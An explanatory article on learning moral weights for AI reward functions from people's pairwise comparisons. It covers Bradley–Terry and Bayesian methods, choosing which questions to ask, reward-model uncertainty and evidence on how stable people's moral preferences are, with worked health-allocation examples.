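# Combining the moral weights of people who disagree in learned reward functions

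## Moral weights and reward functions learned from comparisons

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a score. Developers train an AI system to bring about high-scoring outcomes, or instruct it to choose them. When the outcomes matter morally, as they do when a system helps decide who receives a donor organ, the reward function needs moral weights, which are numbers that set how much one good counts against another. Developers can learn these weights by asking people which of two options they prefer, repeating the question with other pairs, and looking for weights that reproduce the answers. Different people's answers lead to different weights, but the system usually needs a single ranking of its options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's values into one reward, ranking or choice. Most of the known rules come from statistics, voting theory and the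 economics of bargaining.

### Features and weights

Most work on moral weights uses a linear reward function. The designer describes each outcome $x$ by a list of features, which are measurable properties that bear on how good the outcome is: years of life gained, say, or the number of people harmed. Each feature has a moral weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

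If life-years have a weight of 0.6 and access for poorer patients a weight of 0.2, one extra unit of life-years makes up for losing three units of access. The linear form is attractive for moral questions because the rate of exchange between two goods is one weight divided by the other, so anyone who thinks the rate is wrong can point to it.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, learned weights of this kind for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They described the system by six features and fitted a separate set of weights to each of 26 respondents from academic communities. On average, years of life gained per donor heart received a weight of 0.37, and one-year survival among listed patients who get no transplant received 0.28. The rest went to the overall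 transplant rate (0.12), the rates for two disadvantaged groups (0.10 and 0.09) and the distance a heart travels (0.04). The team had rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each weight measures the value of moving a feature across its full range. By the average weights, raising life-years by 10% of its range is worth about as much as raising survival without a transplant by 13% of its range. If the range of life-years had been wider, the same moral view would have produced a larger weight, so interpreting a weight requires knowing how its feature was scaled.

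The respondents disagreed widely. The weight on waiting-list survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The weight on transplants to patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few respondents must have cared a lot about these transplants and most must have cared little.

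A linear reward function gives the tenth life-year exactly as much weight as the first, and it cannot represent a view like "equity matters only once survival is acceptable". One reason to accept these limits is mathematical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if a reward function may take any shape in which more of a good is never worse, then finding the best option for even two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of features. The other reason is empirical. They asked each respondent ten further questions, and the linear weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding the pairs that respondents called too close to decide. Language models that were also given the respondents' written explanations did slightly worse. However, the comparison with language models covers only 13 people, and the best model trailed the weights by four answers out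 of 130. These results are decent evidence that a linear reward is a workable approximation, but not much evidence for any stronger claim.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

A designer could write the weights down directly instead of asking people questions. Kidney exchanges, which match patients with willing but incompatible donors to other such pairs, mostly work this way. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) report in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that committees often set the weights ad hoc and that the resulting functions are often opaque. Writing the function down isn't feasible for a language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*: judgments about good behaviour rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, and people are much better at recognising acceptable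 behaviour than at defining it.

Few people could say whether waiting-list survival deserves a weight of 0.28 or 0.35, but they can compare two outcomes. In one question from the heart study, option B raised life-years per donor from option A's 9.7 to 10.4 and waiting-list survival from 53.5% to 67.4%, but cut the transplant rate of socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 62.6% to 57.2%. A respondent who picks B accepts that loss in exchange for the gains, which rules out every set of weights under which A scores clearly higher. Respondents needed about 40 such questions on average, with individual totals from 17 to 74.

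These questions are about the results of a whole allocation system. Earlier researchers mostly asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse ends with means, because respondents have to judge the mechanism when their views are about its results.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People do not answer perfectly consistently, least of all when two options are nearly as good as each other. The most common way of allowing for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

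$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

With equal rewards the chance is 50%; a lead of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting uses the formula to infer the weights from the recorded answers. For each answer, let $g$ be the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. The answer adds a penalty of $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which is about 0.05 when $g$ is 3 and about 3.05 when $g$ is −3. The fitted weights minimize the total penalty, which is equivalent to making the recorded answers most probable.

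Another common form of the same model gives each option a positive score $p$, and the chance of choosing $a$ over $b$ is $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Setting $p = e^{r}$ converts one form into the other. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this form with three imaginary patients. Of 100 people comparing each pair, 63 choose $a$ over $b$, 72 choose $a$ over $c$ and 58 choose $b$ over $c$. The fitted scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are close but not exact, because the model has only two free numbers to fit three frequencies.

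Only two numbers are free because multiplying every score by the same factor, or equivalently adding the same constant to every reward, changes no prediction. Doubling all of a person's weights leaves their ranking of the options unchanged, but in the Bradley–Terry model, an option they would have chosen 73% of the time is now chosen 88% of the time. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person answers, not how much they care compared with anybody else. For this reason, many researchers by convention make each person's weights sum to 1.

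### Where researchers have used the method

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate linear reward function for each of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had chosen whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their noise model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. For kidney allocation, Freedman and colleagues had 289 people choose between two fictional patients at a time, and used the resulting scores to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. For food donation, people connected with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, compared organisations that might receive a delivery.

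For language models, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a neural network that serves as the reward function and scores text directly. Nobody lists the features, so although the scores still reflect trade-offs between, say, frankness and kindness, no one can read those trade-offs from the model. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, add hypothetical life-jacket allocation and the distribution of medical resources to the list of domains. They describe much the same procedure in all of them, which is to collect pairwise comparisons, often without letting people abstain, and then fit a Bradley–Terry model or a related one.

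### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is a person or group whose values the designer intends to count in the combined reward function. The studies above consulted very different groups. The food-donation project used a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. The kidney study recruited paid workers online as a proof of concept, and Freedman and colleagues write that a real exchange would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They are unsure about the right mix, since medical training seems to help little in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

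Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers cannot leave it to the AI system or the public. Even if the public votes on who may vote, someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, men voted to enfranchise women. Designers who don't think about standing still decide it by default. If they build a car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants, they give standing only to the occupants, excluding the people who breathe its exhaust.

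Stakeholder theory, which began in management research, offers some tests for who should have a say in a system's design. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) draws on a scheme in which a stakeholder has legitimacy, power or urgency. The paper reserves a say for legitimate stakeholders, those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This restricts the group much more for a hospital than for a public chatbot, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) leaves open whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system like a public chatbot.

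Some affected parties cannot answer comparisons, including animals, as Baum points out, and people who do not exist yet. The designer can either choose a proxy to answer for them or make their welfare a feature of the reward function. These approaches can produce very different rewards, because a proxy's weights are combined with everyone else's, while a feature counts only as much as the human respondents choose to weigh it. *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (Tse, Moret and colleagues, 2025) argues that proposals to align AI systems with human preferences largely disregard animals, and that developers should build in at least a basic level of concern for them. On that view, animal welfare should have a minimum weight that does not depend on the respondents' answers.

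### Three options and three groups

Aggregation rules can be compared on the same numbers in a small fictional case. A health service has to choose between three plans, P, Q and R. Each plan is scored from 0 to 10 on two features, the life-years it gains and the priority it gives to patients who have waited longest. The stakeholders fall into three groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. In each pair of weights, the weight on life-years is listed first.

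| Plan | Life-years | Priority for long waits | Reward for A (45% of people), weights (1, 0) | Reward for B (40%), weights (0.1, 0.9) | Reward for C (15%), weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| R | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.05 | 5.25 |

Group B's reward for R, for instance, is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.05. Group A ranks the plans P, R, Q, and group B ranks them in the opposite order. Group C puts R first and is indifferent between P and Q. No group is a majority.

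R is a compromise, but it is the favourite only within a narrow range of weights. If the weights sum to 1, a person likes R best when life-years get between about 0.476 and 0.526. Below that range they like Q best, and above it they like P best. Members of group C would also be hard to identify from their answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Their reward for R is only 0.25 higher than their reward for P, so they would choose R over P about 56% of the time, while a member of group A would choose P over R about 99% of the time.

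### Uncertainty about one person and disagreement between people

The table assumes that every group's weights are known. A designer never knows real people's weights and has to infer them from their answers. The Moral Machine data contain about 14 comparisons per visitor, and many different sets of weights fit 14 answers almost equally well. More comparisons will usually improve the estimate.

Even if the health service knew the weights of groups A and B exactly, the two groups would still want different plans, and the service would have to decide how to combine their weights. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, treat combining people's judgments as a separate problem from weighing considerations and from handling uncertainty, and argue that choosing a procedure for combining them is itself a moral decision.

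The two questions are easy to confuse because the same numbers can describe either situation. In the table, "45% on (1, 0), 40% on (0.1, 0.9) and 15% on (0.5, 0.5)" describes a population whose members disagree and whose weights are known exactly. The same percentages could also be the health service's best guess about a single patient who has answered a few questions.

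## A probability distribution over one person's moral weights

Suppose a health service wants to know how much a patient values life-years compared with priority for long waits, and the patient has answered a few questions about plans P, Q and R. A few answers cannot settle this, so Bayesian preference learning gives every candidate set of weights a probability and revises the probabilities after each answer.

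### Updating on two answers

The calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability of each set of weights $w$ before any answers come in. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with given weights would give a particular answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to sum to 1, which yields the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(\text{answer} \mid w')\,p(w')}$$

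To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the patient's weight on life-years is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with the rest on long waits, and each value has a prior probability of one third. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with one extra parameter, $\beta = ½$, which multiplies the difference in rewards. A larger $\beta$ means that choices follow the rewards more closely.

The patient first chooses P over Q. If the life-years weight is 0.9, P has a reward of 9 and Q a reward of 1, so half the difference is 4 and the chance of choosing P is 0.98. If the weight is 0.5, the plans tie and the chance is 0.50. If it is 0.1, the chance is 0.02. The patient then chooses R over P.

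| Life-years weight | Prior | Chance of choosing P over Q | Posterior after first answer | Chance of choosing R over P | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

If the patient never made mistakes, the two answers would place the life-years weight between 0.5 and about 0.526. The candidate weight of 0.9 still has a probability of 0.34 only because, under the noise model, someone with that weight has a 14% chance of choosing R by mistake.

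The second answer also left the health service less certain. Entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is, fell from 1.58 to 1.00 after the first answer and rose to 1.13 after the second. Answers reduce uncertainty on average, but a surprising one can increase it.

If the service had to pick a plan now, its choice would depend on how it summarised the posterior. The most probable weight is 0.5, at which R is the best plan. But the average weight is 0.62, and because the reward is linear in the weights, each plan's expected reward is its reward at the average weights, which is 6.2 for P, 5.3 for R and 3.8 for Q. P has the highest expected reward because it is only slightly worse than R if the weight is 0.5 and much better if the weight is 0.9, a possibility the service would ignore if it kept only the best-fitting weights.

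### Sampling when there are many features

Three candidates fit in a table, but six features with ten possible values for each weight would give a million combinations, so researchers draw a sample from the posterior instead of listing it. The Metropolis algorithm starts at some set of weights, proposes a small random change, and computes the prior times the likelihood of all the answers at both the old and new points. It moves if the new product is higher, and if the new product is 30% of the old one, it moves with a probability of 30%. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both points and cancels, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each region of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. For example, the share of visits with a life-years weight above 0.5 estimates the probability that the patient's life-years weight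 is above 0.5.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), Biyik, Anari and Sadigh use an adaptive version of this algorithm for driving and robotics tasks. To speed it up, they replace the logistic curve with a simpler one that gives full likelihood to weights that agree with the answer. For weights that disagree, the likelihood shrinks exponentially the more they disagree.

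The prior matters a lot when there are few answers, and many researchers start from a uniform one. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build theirs feature by feature for robots that have already watched a person do the task. The prior keeps what the robot learned about features the person handled carefully, is flat on features the person neglected, and puts the weight near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions, averaged over 20 set-ups. It also helped in a study with 12 people, although in that study the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Assuming a weight near zero is harmless for an apple on the robot's table, but for a moral feature it would mean that the designer had judged the feature unimportant before asking anyone.

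### Choosing the next question

Respondents get tired, so many systems pick each question according to what the answers so far have left open. The usual criterion is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the entropy of the posterior. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and David MacKay in 1992. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

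$$\text{gain}(q) = H(\text{answer to } q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer to } q \mid w)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, which *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) interprets as the person's own uncertainty when answering. So a good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give easily. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes maximizing the same quantity as searching for the question on which the candidates in the posterior disagree most.

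Before the patient has answered anything, the health service considers them equally likely to choose P or Q, so the first term is 1 bit. A patient with a life-years weight of 0.1 or 0.9 would answer almost predictably (0.13 bits), while one with a weight of 0.5 would choose at random (1 bit). The average is 0.42 bits, so the gain is 0.58 bits. Asking about R against Q would gain 0.33 bits and R against P 0.29 bits, so P against Q is the best opening question.

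After the first answer, asking P against Q again scores highest on the criterion, with a gain of 0.28 bits, compared with 0.14 for R against Q and 0.13 for R against P. Repeating the question makes sense only if the error in each answer is independent. A real patient would remember the first answer and repeat it, so the second answer would add very little information. The service can forbid exact repeats, but near-repeats raise the same problem.

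Information gain also does not account for whether a question is sensible. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) show that it produced a question for a driving task about whether the car should crash repeatedly into another vehicle or leave the road and drive backwards. They switched to questions that compare the best trajectories for two different, fairly probable sets of weights. A similar rule in the health example would offer only plans that somebody might plausibly want.

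The criterion also assumes that the model of the person is right. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) by comparing selected questions with random ones on simulated respondents. Bayesian selection beat random questions even at high noise levels when the noise was added after the respondent had worked out both rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It lost its advantage at almost every noise level when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. It also gained little or nothing when respondents followed if–then rules that a linear reward cannot express. Bayesian selection also assumes that the weights stay the same throughout the interview, which may not be true of real people.

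A designer learning a person's moral weights wants to know how the person balances features against each other, and directing their attention to one feature can hide that balance. Merker, Walker and Bobu's robot could ask the person to concentrate on the neglected feature. This made questions easier to answer and, in the study with people, improved the learned reward. But in simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

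### Whose uncertainty the posterior describes

The 0.63 in the table reflects the health service's uncertainty about one patient. The patient may have been certain since the first question that both goods matter equally. More answers would then make the service more certain without changing the patient's view.

The reverse can happen too. A patient might be torn between valuing only life-years and valuing only long waits, and so pick between P and Q at random. After enough answers, the posterior will concentrate on 0.5, the only candidate weight that predicts even odds. The service would then be confident in that weight, and the posterior would not show that the patient is still torn.

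The posterior also doesn't describe a spread of views across people. According to *Soft Specialists* (2026), each set of parameters in a posterior is meant to be a plausible explanation of all the data on its own. Suppose the service mistakenly feeds two patients' answers into the calculation above, one choosing P over Q and the other Q over P. Starting from a probability of one third for each possible weight, the posterior gives 0.88 to a life-years weight of 0.5 and 0.06 to each extreme. With ten such answers from each patient, almost all the probability is on 0.5. If the patients' true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the service has become practically certain of a view that neither of them holds. Describing a population requires a different model, with separate weights for each person.

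### Scale and noise

The likelihood depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward difference. A life-years weight of 0.9 and a long-waits weight of 0.1 with $\beta$ = ½ predict the same answers as weights of 0.45 and 0.05 with $\beta$ = 1. Comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, however many there are, so the designer has to fix the scale by convention. Biyik and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common practice is to set $\beta$ to 1, and estimating it requires a calibration reward function the designer already knows. Making the weights sum to 1, as in the worked example, also fixes the scale. The designer can then estimate $\beta$ from how consistently the person answers.

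Perfectly consistent answers would reveal even less about scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noiseless comparisons stay the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. They reveal only an order, whereas under Bradley–Terry noise the frequency of a person's mistakes also shows how large the gaps between rewards are relative to the noise. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) shows that noise with a known shape makes weights easier to estimate. Without any assumption about the noise, passively collected comparisons do not always allow a learner to recover the weights.

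Some of what seems to be information about the patient therefore comes from the designer's assumption. If the health service had used $\beta$ = 1 in the worked example, the probability of equal weights after the same two answers would have been 0.91 instead of 0.63.

Asking people how strongly they prefer an option does not remove the ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a public dataset in which annotators graded the strength of their preferences. When annotators preferred the same option, stronger grades from them predicted more agreement from a held-out annotator. But the data could not show whether a strong grade meant a larger difference in reward or a larger difference relative to the noise.

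The scale of a person's weights doesn't affect their own ranking of the plans, but it matters once the health service adds different people's rewards together. Take one member of group A, with weights (1, 0), and one member of group B, with weights (0.1, 0.9). Their rewards add up to 11 for P and 9 for Q, so P wins. Suppose the member of A answers in a hurry, with a $\beta$ of ⅛, and the member of B answers carefully, with a $\beta$ of ½. If the service sets $\beta$ to 1 for both and lets the size of the weights adjust, it will eventually learn (0.125, 0) for A and (0.05, 0.45) for B. The totals become 1.75 for P and 4.5 for Q, so Q now wins only because the member of B answered more carefully.

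*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies continuously from one annotator to the next, which makes a single noise level for everyone doubtful. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) partly addresses this by asking everyone about the same pair and comparing how consistently they answer. This puts their noise levels on a common scale if everyone has the same reward function, but groups A and B have different ones. If A's members choose P over Q more reliably than B's members choose Q over P, they may be more careful, or they may see a larger gap between the plans (10 against 8).

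Ratings on a shared numerical scale do not solve the problem either. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that one annotator may score between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, and that averaging then favours whoever uses larger numbers. Making everyone's weights sum to 1 stops careful respondents from gaining extra influence, but it assumes how much each person should count, and comparisons cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

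### Posteriors for neural reward models

A reward model for a language model can have billions of parameters, so sampling from a posterior over all of them is impractical. Since the parameters are not moral weights, designers can use only the resulting uncertainty about the reward of a particular response.

The most common approximation is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. To save computing power, they often use one large shared network and train only a few small "heads", the final layers that turn the network's internal representation into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that comparisons don't determine the constant in each head's rewards, so the heads' scores can drift apart and suggest disagreement where there is none. A penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero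 prevents this.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from such an ensemble. The team, at Google DeepMind, attached 100 small heads to a reward model of about nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the system generated sixteen responses and requested a choice between the two for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional system trained on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the models continuously as choices arrived, which helped even without the ensemble. A larger reward model stood in for people, with its choices drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula. This made the test favourable, because a single reward function produced every choice and the noise had the form the learner assumed. The team's figure of a thousandfold gain at a million choices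 is an extrapolation.

Last-layer methods treat only the final layer as uncertain. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting parameters and then places a bell curve around them, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, applied this approximation to about 512 parameters of a small language model and used the result to choose questions. After 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted 59.7% of held-out choices, against 56.1% for the standard method. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run. A reward model was again used in place of the annotator. Because the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, the experiment is better evidence that the method is feasible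 than that it performs well.

Subspace methods let the whole network vary, but only along a limited number of directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 200 directions and updated a bell curve over them after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. Over 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method predicted held-out choices at least as well as ensembles, dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network), the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. It ran about five times faster than the ensemble. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of today's language models. Of the three criteria they tested for selecting questions, only information gain did at least as well as random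 selection under all five methods. Disagreement, the kind of criterion that Asghari and colleagues used, was less reliable.

No approximation is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compared head ensembles, ensembles that adapt every layer, dropout and a Bayesian last layer on several preference datasets. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the head ensemble on one dataset. The size of the underlying model, and whether developers had already tuned it to predict preferences, affected the scores more than the choice of method did.

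It is also unclear how much of a large model's real uncertainty an ensemble captures. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that posteriors over parameters become less informative as models grow, and that the members of large ensembles come to behave alike. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's uncertainty into a visible part, which ensembles can detect, and an invisible part, which they miss. It finds that the visible share grows with scale. Both could be true, since an ensemble's spread can shrink while becoming a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. Neither result is specific to reward models.

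All these methods also assume they are modelling one person. Zhou and Biyik designed theirs for a single annotator because a bell curve has only one peak. When they trained on labels from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, which they attributed to the annotators' differing preferences.

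## Whether people have stable moral weights to be learned

A posterior over a person's moral weights describes that person properly only if they have one set of weights and keep it while they answer. The simplest test is to ask people the same question again a few days later.

### Repeating the question

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran this test on kidney allocation. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. The team ran two versions, recruiting 30 people for one and 82 for the other, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

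On easy comparisons, people chose the same patient about 99% of the time. On the three hard ones in the larger version, 12–14% of answers went against the participant's own more frequent choice. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. All but 5 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one of the six comparisons. These changes don't seem to be due to haste, since a pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. For the pair described above, answers that went against a participant's usual choice also took longer, at 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1 for answers that matched it.

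Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with eight features and 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Depending on the comparison, participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and they did so more often when some features favored one patient and some the other. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar instability outside kidney allocation, in a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong where 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. But the kidney participants were laypeople deciding hypothetical cases, and doctors or patients might be more or less stable.

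People can change their answers even when their weights stay the same. In the health-service example, members of group C have fixed weights, but under the Bradley–Terry model they choose R over P only 56% of the time. If the service asked them twice, they would contradict themselves 49% of the time, compared with about 2% for members of group A. The kidney data fit this pattern, since people changed their answers most often on pairs that got similar scores from their own fitted weights.

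A more direct test is to fit a separate model to each session and check whether the models agree. Boerstler and colleagues did this over every possible pair of patients. In the larger version, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Two models of an artificial respondent who followed one rule without error agreed on 89%. They take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. But random errors would lower agreement even if a person's weights were fixed, so an artificial respondent who sometimes made mistakes would have been a fairer comparison. Keswani and colleagues have better evidence, because agreement between their session models declined as the time between sessions grew, and a constant level of noise can't explain that. The decline was slight, with a correlation of −0.12.

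Some people changed much more than others. When the team split the 404 participants at the median on both measures, 147 were stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 were unstable in both. Among the unstable participants, the importance of each feature kept shifting, and in three of four tests a model trained on one session got worse at predicting answers as time went on. The stable participants changed too, but in a more orderly way, relying more and more on the feature that already mattered most to them. A designer can't tell from the choices alone whether they were working out what they cared about, in which case the designer should prefer their later answers, or getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better.

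### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about their kidney allocation decisions for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a linear reward can only approximate. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, or ignored small differences between the two patients on a feature. Four participants changed their opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

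Flanigan and Si searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling a choice difficult, and found at least one sign in 18 of the 20. One participant, who had to choose between 10 more years for a patient with a dependant and 20 more years for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

People's stated weights are an imperfect check on the learned ones. In the 404-person study, those who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Their ratings differed most from the fitted importances among people with the most stable answers, apparently because they named more features than they used. The difference between groups was only borderline significant.

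### Ratings used to train language models

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for the same problem in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful prompts were. Annotators rarely rate the same item twice, so the researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to pair closely related items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

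The PluriHarms figure is probably too high, because it includes prompts that differ in how harmful they are. Among the 281 pairs of ratings for prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Ratings can also change when preferences haven't, if someone uses the scale differently from one day to the next, so these rates aren't comparable with those from the kidney studies.

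In PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had given different ratings to identical exchanges. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers from people who have no opinion to report. One annotator had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers had selected the 44 cases because the ratings disagreed, so the share of non-attitudes among them can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

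Inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms did not average out over many annotators, as purely random errors would. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. It is still unknown whether removing the highly inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

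### Several priorities in one person

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person can answer inconsistently without being careless. The person has several weighted priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules, and a decision rule specifies what to do in every case that could arise. For example, someone might want a rule for runaway trolleys that saves as many people as possible, protects their family, and does not place harm disproportionately on one group.

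Faced with a single comparison, the person works out how strongly each priority favours one option over the other. They add up the weighted support for the first option, $s^+$, and separately the support for the second, $s^-$. If the total $s^+ + s^-$ is below a threshold, they are indifferent. If the total is large enough but the two sides are close, they are in conflict:

$$|s^+ - s^-| < \tau\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

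Here $\tau$ sets how clearly one side must outweigh the other before the person can decide. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference $s^+ - s^-$, so it treats support of 0.05 against 0 the same as support of 0.50 against 0.45. Yet the first could be a choice between running over a plastic bag and running over an old sandwich, and the second a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers.

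Some priorities create a further difficulty because people who hold them cannot judge one case without knowing what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si call these priorities inseparable. Proportionality is one, since whether a group has had its share depends on all the decisions together. Equal treatment is another, because it requires the same decision in cases that differ only in, say, the patient's ethnicity.

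In their smallest example, a rule must give each of two equally useful goods to one of two people, a and b. The respondent mainly wants equality but slightly favours a, who is family. With a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring a, the possible rules score as follows.

| Rule | Equality (weight 0.9) | Family (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
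| Both goods to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the learner asks who should get the first good. Equality favours a by 1 point if b will get the second good, and b by 1 point if a will. The question doesn't specify which, so for a respondent who treats both possibilities alike, equality cancels out and only the family priority affects the answer. The respondent leans towards a for the first good, and likewise for the second. A learner that assumes the cases are separate can fit these answers perfectly with a reward that contains only the family priority. It will then give both goods to a, which scores 0.10 when 0.95 was possible.

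Flanigan and Si prove that any weight on equality below 1 would produce the same answers, up to the noise level, so more comparisons of this kind cannot help distinguish those weights. The proof relies on the respondent treating the possible background decisions symmetrically, which real people may not do. Someone who remembers giving the first good to recipient a might give the second to recipient b, and the learner would probably misclassify that as noise.

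Designers can avoid some of this by asking about whole policies, as in the heart transplant study, which used the transplant rates of disadvantaged groups as features. But that only works for concerns the designers thought to include. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities, then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons, but they leave developing this method to future work.

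### Letting people report indecision

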